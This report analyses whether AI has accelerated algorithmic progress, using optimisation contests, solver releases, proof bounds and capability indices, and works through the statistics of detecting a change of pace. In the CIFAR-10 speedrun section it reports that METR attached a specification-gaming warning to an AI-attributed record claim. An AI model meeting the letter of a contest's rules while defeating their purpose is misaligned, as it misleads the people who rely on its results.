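Timing needs the same care. In February 2025 the organisers changed which steps they timed and banned a compiler setting, which added almost four seconds to the existing record, more than most later records have saved. Times also differ between machines of the same specification. Three Yale students set a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that the previous record program, officially timed at about 82 seconds, took 86 on the H100 machine the students rented. That 5% gap is larger than the median record's improvement since January 2025, which was about 1%.

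The table shows the pace in each period, calculated from the contest's documentation, METR's data and the list of records in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

| Period | Record at start and end | Doublings of speed per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 6.1 |
| February to July 2025 | 180 to 178 seconds | under 0.1 |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 178 to 86 seconds | 1.6 |
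| March to October 2026, without the latest run | 86 to 39.9 seconds | 1.8 |
| March to October 2026, with the latest run | 86 to 6.7 seconds | about 6 |

AI systems first received credit for a record in late 2025, so the first two rows are the closest to a pre-AI baseline. Progress from July 2025 to March 2026 was slow compared with progress in the first row but much faster than in the second.

#### Catching up with known methods

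Records in a new contest tend to improve quickly because the starting point is behind the state of the art. Karpathy's run reproduced a model from 2019, so the first contestants only had to add the many better techniques that researchers had published since then.

In April 2026, with help from Anthropic's Claude, METR classified the 77 speedrun records that 36 contributors had set by March, rating how original each idea was and where it came from. An idea could be imported directly from a paper or a software library, adapted with substantial changes, or invented for the speedrun. The first 20 records, set by January 2025, mostly used imported or adapted ideas. The only invention among them was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models have since adopted. A third of the later records used ideas invented for the speedrun.

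Over the whole period, training became 31 times faster. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and invented ones 1.6. Ideas that METR rated as shallow or moderate account for about 21 of the 31. One example is record 12, which cut the training time by 30% by using a newly released component of the PyTorch library. The component was sophisticated, but using it took little invention. These ratings are judgements made with the help of a language model, but the shift from borrowing to inventing is large enough that it would remain even if a good many records were misclassified.

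The steep early slope therefore measures how fast people could apply five years of existing research to one program, and is weak evidence of how fast they could produce new research. Once little of the existing research was left to apply, the record hardly improved for half a year.

The record time then began to fall again. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from that period, with rough estimates of the time each one saved. By those estimates, changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and better engineering saved about nine. The only record credited to AI in those months saved two seconds.

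#### Records credited to AI

By April 2026, four records named an AI system alongside a human contributor. All four systems were built for research or optimization, not as general coding assistants. The sizes below come from Brunborg's list.

- Hiverge, from the company of the same name, improved how the eight processors share the work and adjusted some connections inside the model (1.2%).
- Locus, from Intology, merged several steps of the loss calculation into one program for the graphics processor (0.9%).
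- Aster, from Aster Lab, improved the way such programs read memory (0.5%).
- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter passages (1.3%). It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months.

Together, the four ideas cut the time by just under 4%. All were imported or adapted, and METR rated none of them as deep. But METR found much the same for recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that AI systems have shallower ideas than people. The records also don't show how much guidance the human partners gave or how many attempts failed.

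By August METR's count had risen to five. The fifth may be from Recursive, a company whose automated system lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a June post by @ypwang61 on Backlist. That 3% reduction would be more than twice as large as any of the first four.

The credits probably understate AI's role. The Yale students took some of their ideas from long research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, yet their record counts as human. METR thinks this kind of AI help could conceivably explain the faster progress of late 2025 and early 2026. However, the company Prime Intellect collected about 10,000 runs by agents working on the speedrun and found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

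Records of human effort are just as sparse. METR, which also ran its own agents on the task, interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain.

#### Extending the record back to 2019

A longer baseline would have to start with OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Whitfill and Gundlach have each tried to build one, and their totals look very different. Whitfill gives a roughly 700-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, the same as Cunningham and colleagues, while Gundlach gives a reduction in cost of about 75-fold.

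Gundlach's and Whitfill's figures differ mostly because they include different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model as up to $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in Karpathy's 2024 reproduction, which is apparently where the factor of 75 comes from. That comparison ends at about the time the speedrun started, and it includes cheaper hardware, which Gundlach puts at roughly a factor of ten. Of the rest, a factor of three came from using fewer operations, thanks to better text and less repetition of it, and a little over two from keeping the processors busier. Whitfill's figure excludes cheaper hardware but includes the speedrun's gains up to 2026.

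The two become roughly comparable if we divide 75 by ten for hardware and multiply by the speedrun's 31, which gives about 230. That is still only a third of Whitfill's total, but the 2019 inputs are poorly known. OpenAI never reported how many passes GPT-2 made through its training text, and published guesses range from 12 to 100. Gundlach assumed ten and considers a threefold error possible.

Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's estimate that the cost fell from about $43,000 to $73. The target for that estimate is a combined score on 22 tests instead of a loss. Many of the improvements behind the drop in cost came from the speedrun's code.

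Whitfill and Gundlach nearly agree when counting only the operations used in training, with estimated gains of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Gundlach treats the contest as a stand-in for progress since 2019 and spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over those seven years. A gain of that size took less than two years from the contest's start, a rate of more than six times a year. An analyst who took the second rate as normal would greatly overestimate progress in the years that followed.

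Gundlach's analysis also supports the contest as a measure of algorithmic efficiency. Nearly all of the speed-up from 2024 to 2026 came from needing fewer operations, and better use of the hardware contributed only a factor of 1.1. The operation counts are estimates by AI models. Gains were similar but slightly smaller on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. In an early example from the contest's documentation, the October 2024 version was more than three times as fast as Karpathy's baseline on the small model, but cut the cost of training the large one by only a factor of 2.5.

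#### The fall to 6.7 seconds

Between June and late October 2026, contestants cut the record from about 77 seconds to 39.9. Most of that reduction came from one entry, which combined half a dozen changes and cut the time by 41%. On 28 October Brunborg reported a run of 6.7 seconds, a proportionally larger improvement than all the records since January 2025 combined.

The method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much to rely on them. The gain is greatest on text that recurs word for word. For instance, the validation sample includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, the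 new model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

The target loss is still 3.28, but reaching it no longer measures the same thing. In early 2025 the record program learned from 0.73 billion tokens. Brunborg's program looks up text in a collection about 50 times as large, and much of its low loss comes from finding text rather than learning to predict it. There is a good case for ending a series on learning efficiency at the 39.9-second entry or earlier, since that entry also used a large table of token sequences. In very short runs, start-up and data loading also take up a larger share of the time. Gundlach anticipated this problem and recommends counting operations and training text instead of seconds.

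### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Contestants compete to train a classifier to 94% accuracy on its test images in the shortest time, using a single Nvidia A100 processor. Several features of the Muon optimizer were developed in this contest before the NanoGPT speedrunners adopted Muon, which also cut the CIFAR-10 record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

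In August 2026 the newest acknowledged record belonged to Hiverge's AI system, which had cut the time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly two. A later claim of 1.828 seconds, attributed to Fulcrum and Anthropic's model Fable, would cut it by a further 8% if valid, but had not been acknowledged. METR attached a warning about specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

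METR did not find either step outstandingly large for this contest, and Hiverge's was about the size of Muon's. Hiverge's system gained 23% here and 1.2% on NanoGPT, so one result is weak evidence of what a system can do elsewhere. The contest's weakness as a baseline is that it has few records, each a sizeable jump. Because a typical step is a fifth or more, an analyst would need many years of results to tell a faster pace from a lucky year, and a two-second run leaves room for few more steps of that size.

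### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize rewards contestants for compressing a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any of it. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it. Entries must run on one ordinary processor, without graphics processors, and within time and memory limits. Compression is closely related to language modelling, because the better a program predicts the next piece of text, the fewer bits it needs to record it.

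The score, like a chess rating, doesn't translate directly into algorithmic efficiency. The contest is useful as a baseline because it began in 2006, long before language models could write code. The text hasn't changed since then, although contestants had to compress only the first tenth of it until 2020.

The contest's weakness is that it has made few awards. METR dated the leaderboard's last change to October 2023, which appears to be a year too early, since Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won an award in October 2024. By August 2026 the record had stood for nearly two years, or nearly three by METR's date. Long gaps were normal in this contest before AI could have helped, so the latest one is almost no evidence about AI's effect. No entry credits a language model with writing the compressor.

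A separate ranking, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, uses the same gigabyte without the prize's limits on hardware, and its standings have changed quickly. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) describes an entry that took second place on 7 September 2026. It uses only a neural network, which keeps learning as it processes the file. He later reduced the compressed size to 105.39 megabytes, but by 19 November that result ranked only 13th, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. At least eleven better results had appeared in about ten weeks, including one of 89.35 megabytes.

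That entry needed four processor cores for two days, whereas tufazip needs two top-end graphics processors for a week, so extra hardware can't explain the entry's lead over tufazip. But the dozen entries above tufazip all combine a Transformer with older, hand-built prediction methods. Many may be variations on one successful idea, which would make the burst closer to a single advance than to a dozen.

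## Why few series qualify and how large a change they could show

Few of the records described so far meet the requirements for a baseline. In the table below, a reading is pre-AI if it came before the first credited AI contribution to its series, or before 2026 if nobody has credited one.

| Series | Start | Last reading | Readings before AI | What stays fixed | Are AI contributions labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
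| CPLEX releases | 1991 | 2007 | 12 versions | Machine and time limit | Ended before AI |
| Gurobi releases | 2022 | November 2026 | 4 yearly gains | Machine, within each comparison | No |
| MIPLIB solution log | By 2019 | August 2026 | At most 28 updates | Problems, not machines | No |
| SAT contests, as analysed in 2013 | 2007 | 2011 | 3 contests | Some problems; machine until 2009 | Ended before AI |
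| Stockfish | 2013 | August 2026 | Every development version for 12 years | Machine, time limit, opponent | If contributors disclose them |
| Census of exact algorithms | 1940 | 2019 | 163 improvements | Definition of each problem | Ended before AI |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | 1969 | October 2026 | 6 improvements after 2010, others earlier | Definition of the problem | Yes |
| Hutter Prize | 2006 | October 2024 | A few awards | Text (enlarged in 2020), hardware limits | If contestants disclose them |
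| NanoGPT speedrun | May 2024 | October 2026 | More than 20 records | Target loss, processors | If contestants disclose them |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | By 2024 | August 2026 | A few records | Target accuracy, processor | If contestants disclose them |
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012 | 2019 | 6 models | Target accuracy | Ended before language models helped |
| Unit costs of technologies | Varies | 2013 | 8 to 79 yearly costs each | Unit of output | Ended before AI |

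Five of the twelve series ended before AI could have helped much, so they have no later pace to compare with the earlier one. The Hutter Prize, the CIFAR-10 speedrun and the matrix exponent continued, but each has few steps. The MIPLIB log doesn't record how much computation a solution took, and the NanoGPT speedrun was only about a year and a half old when AI systems began to receive credit for records.

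That leaves Stockfish, whose rating will flatten as more of its games end in draws, and Gurobi, which has four recent yearly gains. Gurobi also published gains for much older releases, but the solver was improving much faster around 2010, so including those gains would overstate its recent pace.

### Why there are so few

Most research produces nothing that people can track with a single number. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge each other's work on qualitative grounds. The single scores that do exist are generally for problems whose answers are easy to check.

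Lists of open problems don't supply the missing baselines. The Open Problems Project, for instance, lists 78 questions in computational geometry, many of which ask for an algorithm or a bound on complexity. Researchers had resolved 13 by 2010 and have resolved four since, in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. The list also doesn't show when problems were added, so nobody can reliably calculate what share of the open ones were resolved each year.

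The algorithms that people measure may not be typical. Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress was unusually fast or slow, and that a published score can draw effort away from qualities that are harder to measure. Developers may also give up some speed to make programs general and easy to maintain. Grace therefore trusts contests planned in advance more than histories compiled afterwards.

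Even when a field has a score, what the score measures often changes. Grace studied three SAT contests that used 1,294 industrial and handmade problems in total. Only 279 of these appeared in more than one contest, and only 14 appeared in all three. Farmer and Lafond had similar trouble with prices, since products such as television sets change considerably from one decade to the next. They decided against removing every questionable series because that would have left little data.

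Keeping the target fixed creates the opposite problem, because people eventually run out of improvements to make. The maximum subarray problem has had an optimal algorithm since 1982, and OpenAI's proof of November 2026 rules out any matrix multiplication exponent below the 9/4 reached in October.

A series also needs somebody to keep measuring, often without pay or academic credit. Stockfish's record, for example, depends on an outside party. METR had AI agents collect and analyse its data, which should make updates easier, but it expects that some mistakes remain.

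Companies have a commercial reason to measure their own products, but they control the test problems. Gurobi based one edition of its long-run comparison on 9,423 models from an internal library. It discarded 960 because of inconsistent answers and 2,641 because no version of its software could solve them, and calculated the speed-up from the 3,517 models in its slowest category. Outsiders can't rerun this test or easily interpret changes between editions. From one edition to the next, the published speed-up rose from 91-fold to 92-fold, but the number of models that the newest version left unsolved also rose, from 197 to 245.

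Except in the case of proofs, it is usually too late to make a measurement that nobody made at the time, because old programs get lost or stop running.

### Fixed trends and random walks

Even a well-kept series varies from year to year. How large a change it could reveal depends partly on whether an unusually good year has a lasting effect. The simplest model is a fixed trend with noise:

log E(t) = a + b·t + e(t)

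Here E(t) is efficiency in year t, b is the slope, and e(t) is a random deviation that affects only that year. In a random walk with drift, each year instead starts from wherever the previous one ended:

log E(t) = log E(t − 1) + b + e(t)

Suppose a solver on its trend line normally gains 10% a year but gains 20% this year. Under a fixed trend, the extra gain is temporary, so we should expect a gain of only about 1% next year as the solver returns to its old line. Under a random walk, we should expect the solver to keep the extra gain and improve by another 10% next year.

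The random walk is usually the better model for algorithms, because programmers who find a good idea keep using it. The fixed trend better describes measurement errors, such as those from a test machine that ran slowly one year.

Cost data also favour the random walk. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) related costs to cumulative production for 51 products and technologies, using either the levels of both quantities or their yearly changes. The equations for levels generally left more variation unexplained. In about half of the cases, a standard check also indicated that the relationship between the levels might be spurious, which can happen when two quantities both drift over time. But most such series are too short for formal tests to show which model is right.

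The choice of model greatly affects how certain a slope appears. With 21 yearly readings and random deviations of the same size, the standard error of the slope (the typical error in estimating it) is about six times smaller under a fixed trend than under a random walk. Fitting the usual interrupted time series equation by ordinary regression assumes a fixed trend. If efficiency follows a random walk, analysts who use this method will often find a break where none exists.

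### How precisely a series can show a change

In a random walk, the slope is the average yearly gain. K is the standard deviation of the yearly gains, which are measured in natural logarithms. A K of 0.05 means that gains typically differ from their average by about five percentage points.

Suppose there are m yearly gains before the breakpoint and n after it. If the gains are independent of each other, the average before the break has a variance of K²/m, and the average after it has a variance of K²/n. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference between the two slopes has a variance of K²/m + K²/n. Its standard error is the square root:

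K·√(1/m + 1/n)

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors leads to the same result. If a forecaster estimates a slope from m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead, the expected squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m). Dividing the error by τ gives the error per year, whose expected square is K²(1/τ + 1/m).

The shorter period limits precision most. With a single gain after the break, the standard error is 1.12K if four gains came before it, and still 1.01K if 37 did. Taking readings more often adds little precision, because the average gain depends only on the first and last readings and the time between them. Weekly tests of Stockfish can improve the estimate of K and help to date a break, but making the slope much more certain takes more years of data.

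A difference is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. When K is well known, this requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors. A true change of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured change smaller as larger. The minimum detectable change is commonly defined as the true change that would pass 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors.

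Farmer and Lafond's transistor data show what this means for a long record. Over 37 yearly changes, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year, a logarithmic slope of −0.50, with a K of 0.24. If someone had extended the series by three years to look for an effect of AI, the minimum detectable change would have been

2.8 × 0.24 × √(1/37 + 1/3) ≈ 0.40

The cost would have had to start falling by about 59% a year instead of 39%. Solar panel prices vary more relative to their slope, with a K of 0.15 around a fall of about 10% a year. Three more years of data would probably reveal a change only if prices began to fall by about 30% a year.

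### How large Gurobi's next gain had to be

Gurobi's releases from 2022 to 2025 solved mixed-integer programs 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 8.2% faster than the versions before them. The natural logarithms of the speed ratios are 0.122, 0.083, 0.123 and 0.079. They average 0.102, which corresponds to a gain of 10.7%, and their standard deviation is 0.0243. The standard error for comparing one new release with these four is

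0.0243 × √(1/4 + 1/1) ≈ 0.0272

Four gains give only a rough idea of K, whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.09. To allow for this, statisticians replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution, which is 3.18 in this case. The threshold for the next release is therefore

0.102 + 3.18 × 0.0272 ≈ 0.188

or a gain of about 21%. A release would have to bring almost twice the usual gain to differ significantly from the earlier ones. For an 80% chance of passing the test, its expected gain would have to be about 24%.

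With so few readings, one wrong number can change the result considerably. Using the 0.6% that METR lists for 2025 instead of Gurobi's 8.2% lowers the average gain to 8.7%, more than doubles K to 0.055, and raises the threshold to 32%.

The next release, Gurobi 14.0, came out in November 2026 with a gain of 26%. That is above the 21% threshold, and if the pace had not changed, a result this far from the average would occur only about 2% of the time. But if the 26% is for hard models, it falls below the threshold, which is 36% based on the four earlier gains on such models.

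Gurobi announced the figure as an average "runtime improvement" on a large internal library of models, but did not say how difficult the models were. The wording could also mean that the new version takes 26% less time, which would make it 35% faster, still just short of the threshold for hard models.

More releases would make the test more sensitive. By the end of 2029, there will be four releases on each side of the break. If the yearly gains remain about as uneven as before, an average gain of about 15.5% since 2026 would then be enough to show a change.

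### What raises the threshold

The formula assumes that an unusually good year doesn't make another good year more or less likely to follow. In practice, good years often follow good years, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. Averaging measurements over each year can produce this pattern even when the underlying quantity follows a random walk.

Farmer and Lafond account for autocorrelation by letting a share θ of each year's surprise carry over into the following year. In their model, when there are many years on both sides of a break, the standard error grows by a factor of

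(1 + θ) / √(1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond found that a θ of 0.63 best matched the size of their forecast errors. That value makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, so someone who ignored it would find a statistically significant change about 15% of the time when nothing had changed, instead of 5%. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave a θ of only 0.25, which makes the standard error 1.2 times as large. They used one value for all technologies because the individual series were too short for reliable estimates.

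Choosing the breakpoint after looking at the data also produces false alarms. METR named January 2026 as its candidate breakpoint before Gurobi released version 14.0, so testing the new release against that date requires no correction for this.

Suppose instead that someone had looked at all five gains and picked the largest as the break. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the five candidates, giving 1%. This raises the threshold from 21% to about 30%, so Gurobi's 26% no longer passes.

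Testing many series creates a similar problem. If METR's seven series were independent and nothing had changed in any of them, separate tests at the 5% level would still find at least one significant change about 30% of the time. Dividing the 5% by seven gives a threshold of about 0.7% for each series, which Gurobi's result of roughly 2% would not meet. Gurobi also publishes separate gains for linear, mixed-integer and nonlinear problems, so an analyst could pick whichever changed most. Each correction reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

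### How often a count would reveal a doubling

Averaging yearly gains works poorly for proved bounds, because the bound for any given problem stays the same in most years. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of hardware with the large but infrequent improvements in algorithms. Instead of averaging, an analyst can count improvements across many problems.

Their census contains 163 improvements from 1940 to 2019, or about two a year.

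If improvements arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, the probability of exactly k improvements in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ·e^(−λ) / k!

If a series averages two improvements a year, five or more will occur by chance in 5.3% of years, just above the 5% significance threshold. A significant increase therefore requires at least six in a year, which happens by chance in 1.7% of years.

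If AI doubled the true rate to four a year, the probability of at least six improvements in a year would be only 21%, so a test after one year would miss the doubling about four times out of five. Detection becomes more likely if the faster pace lasts.

| Length of the doubling | Improvements expected at the old rate | Number needed for significance | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
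| 1 year | 2 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 years | 6 | 11 | 65% |
| 5 years | 10 | 16 | 84% |

The rate would have to rise to about eight improvements a year, four times the old average, for the increase to have an 80% chance of being detected within one year.

These calculations probably make the test look better than it is. If researchers now improve only one family a year, because many algorithms have reached their limits, the test would detect a one-year doubling of that rate about one time in seven. Improvements also tend to cluster, as the two for optimal binary search trees did in 1971. This makes unusually productive years more common, so six improvements in a year would be weaker evidence of a lasting change than the Poisson distribution implies.

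### Combining several series

An analyst can get around these limits by pooling several short series, after dividing each change of slope by its own standard error. This puts the changes on a common scale, which is necessary because a chess engine's rating and a solver's speed have different units and vary by different amounts. Lafond and colleagues handled the same problem with the costs of different technologies by dividing each forecast error by the size of error they expected for that technology.

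If AI raised the slope of seven independent series by one standard error each, a test on any one of them would detect the change 17% of the time, assuming K is known. A test on all seven combined would detect it 75% of the time, because the combined change is √7, or about 2.6, standard errors.

Farmer and Lafond considered pooling essential because their series were so short. They assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random walk, each with its own slope and K but all with the same θ. They doubted that θ was the same for every technology, but the model still predicted the overall spread of forecast errors well. Long series allow far more test forecasts than short ones, so they count for more in the pool, but giving every technology equal weight did not change the main results.

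Pooling series to look for an effect of AI requires further assumptions, including that the series are independent. This is doubtful, because progress in one series can spread to another. Muon helped set records in both the CIFAR-10 and NanoGPT speedruns, and better commercial solvers can help people find new solutions to MIPLIB problems. If every pair of series had a correlation of 0.3, seven series would provide only as much information as two and a half independent ones, and the chance of detecting the change in this example would fall from 75% to about 35%.

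Pooling also works best when AI affects all the series by a similar amount relative to their usual variation. If AI raises one slope by three standard errors and has no effect on the other six, a test of that series alone would detect the change about 85% of the time, but a test of the whole pool would detect it only about 20% of the time. Such uneven effects are plausible, because Hiverge's system gained much more in the CIFAR-10 speedrun than in the NanoGPT one.

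Choosing a breakpoint is also difficult because AI tools reached different fields at different times, so a single date would be too early for some series and too late for others. Analysts can choose a separate date for each series, but they have to do it without looking at the results. Otherwise, the pooled analysis will combine seven breaks that each looked striking by chance.

Finally, each series needs enough readings to estimate its own K. The Hutter Prize has too few awards for this, and the steps in the matrix exponent are too irregular for a yearly standard deviation to be informative. If only four of METR's seven series were usable, the chance of detecting the change in the original example would fall from 75% to about 52%, even if those four were fully independent.

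## Tests for a recent change of slope

METR, Epoch AI and Anthropic have all tested whether progress sped up recently. METR began with public records of discoveries, including seven of the efficiency series described so far. The other tests use scores for what AI models can do. Those scores also rise when companies spend more on computing, so a steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean algorithms are improving faster.

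### Seven optimization records

METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* on 14 August 2026. METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every public record of discoveries they could find. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of a known algorithm. They marked January 2026 on the graphs as a date when AI's effects might have become visible, and judged by eye whether the slope had changed. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR calls its conclusions "very loose observations".

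None of the seven optimization series showed a clear acceleration, not even the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns, where AI systems had set some of the records. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model to improve the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. Cunningham and Rush would have expected such a method to speed up the whole field.

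But several of the series could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. METR's latest figure for Gurobi came from the 2025 release, so that series had no data after the breakpoint. The bound on the matrix-multiplication exponent had improved six times since 2010, or about 0.4 times a year. At that rate, there was a 78% chance of seeing no improvement between January and mid-August. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still have been 61%, so the absence of a new record is almost no evidence against a doubling.

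Stockfish provides much better evidence. If its pace had doubled in January, it would have gained about 30 extra Elo points by August, and chance rarely shifts a measured rating by more than about five. An increase that large should have been visible, unless Stockfish's gains normally vary that much from one half-year to the next. METR's data therefore come close to ruling out a doubling for Stockfish, while for Gurobi and the matrix exponent METR only failed to find one.

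The August result is also out of date, because Gurobi, the NanoGPT speedrun and the matrix exponent have each had an unusually large improvement since then. One such improvement in each doesn't establish a lasting change of slope, and the latest NanoGPT run also changed what the contest measures. METR designed its data collection to allow further updates to the series, but by late November its *Notes* page listed no new version of the test.

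### Software vulnerabilities

METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, has accelerated sharply. The table shows its counts for cURL, a program that transfers data over the internet, the encryption library OpenSSL, the web browser Firefox, and Microsoft's products. The fourth column is based on the same rate continuing for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Labelled as AI finds in 2026 |
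|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

At the 2025 rate, cURL would have had four or five new vulnerabilities by 24 June instead of 36. A change of this size is obvious even against a very short baseline, so the weaknesses that make the optimization series hard to interpret matter much less here.

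The labels are less informative than the totals. At OpenSSL, another nine reports came from people or companies associated with AI, but METR could not verify how they had found the flaws. Without the 15 labelled reports, cURL was still on course for nearly five times its 2025 total. Some contributors may not have mentioned using AI, or people may have been searching harder.

A count also gives minor and serious flaws equal weight. Across METR's sources, counts in the more severe categories generally accelerated less. At cURL, 12 of the 15 labelled reports had the lowest severity rating, compared with ten of the other 21. But the number of cURL vulnerabilities rated above the lowest level rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

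Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited show much slower growth. The security company VulnCheck recorded 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a vulnerability after its disclosure, so it is too early to tell whether this gap will last.

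### Mathematics

In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration but no good baseline. The preprint server arXiv received 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025. As METR points out, the number of papers doesn't measure discoveries.

Lists of open problems come closer to one, but most have too few solutions to show a rate. METR could date the solutions of only 12 of the problems David Hilbert set in 1900, and the latest of those solutions is from 1998. Mathematicians had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which date from 2000, and five of the 18 problems Stephen Smale listed in 1998.

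A list of about 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green has a steadier history, with 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025. Since Green revised it in December 2025, METR has counted two more full solutions and one solution to half a problem. Two of these three involved AI. If all three count as solutions, that is three in about seven and a half months, when the old rate would have produced about one. At the old rate, three or more would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. Green had not yet marked any of the three as solved.

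The largest collection contains problems posed by Paul Erdős, and METR found a clear rise in solutions to them in 2026 as AI systems produced many. METR dated the solutions by the publication years of papers cited on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who warns against using the site to judge how quickly people solve the problems. METR also found an earlier rise in 2024 that it can't explain, so an analyst has to choose whether to treat the pace before 2024 or the faster pace just after it as normal.

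In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the lists of Hilbert and Smale and is also a Millennium problem. This major result strengthens the impression that mathematics has sped up, but it is only the second solution from the Millennium list in 26 years, and two solutions are too few to establish a rate.

### Why some fields sped up more than others

METR offers four possible explanations for these differences. People may be spending far more on finding vulnerabilities than on improving algorithms. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities. Language models may have a greater advantage over people in some fields than in others. Companies may keep more of their discoveries secret in some fields, or poor data may hide an acceleration.

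Poor data clearly explain part of the difference, since some of the optimization series had no new readings. Secrecy is also a plausible cause. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient, but such a gain would not show up in any of METR's seven series. Separating the effect of spending from that of difficulty would require knowing how much computing people had devoted to each field, which METR's data don't include.

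### An alarm for faster progress

Tests of AI models soon become too easy, so no single test can track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues put models and tests on a common scale with the formula

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and with an α of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

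One test for acceleration fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time of models that were the most capable at release. The point where the lines meet is estimated from the data. If the later slope is at least a chosen multiple of the earlier one, such as two, the result counts as an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues tested this method on simulated data with a known true slope. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

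Detection took a few months in the simulations but would take years in a series like Gurobi's. The simulations had dozens of models a year, while Gurobi has one release. Ho and colleagues also scattered the simulated models independently around a fixed trend. If a lucky advance instead carried over into later models, as in a random walk, each additional model would provide less new information and detection would probably take longer.

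The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If the pace increased in 10 out of 100 periods and the method detected every increase, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide what to investigate further, and suggest that more established statistical methods might do better.

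In the real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new slope was 1.95 times the old one, just below the threshold of two, so the method did not count the change as an acceleration, though it would have with a threshold of 1.9.

### Eight curves scored on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to older data and compared how well each predicted the scores of later models, rather than relying on a single threshold. This is a harder test than matching the older data, because a curve that fits every past irregularity will usually predict badly.

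The simplest curve was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another option used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. Epoch AI also tried a line with at most one break, at a date chosen by the data, and five curves that grow steeper over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

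which rises without limit as the time t approaches the date t₀.

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index of several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

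For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the data up to some date, predicted what came next, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance. It then left out observations to check whether the same curve still scored best. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, and reached the same general conclusions each time.

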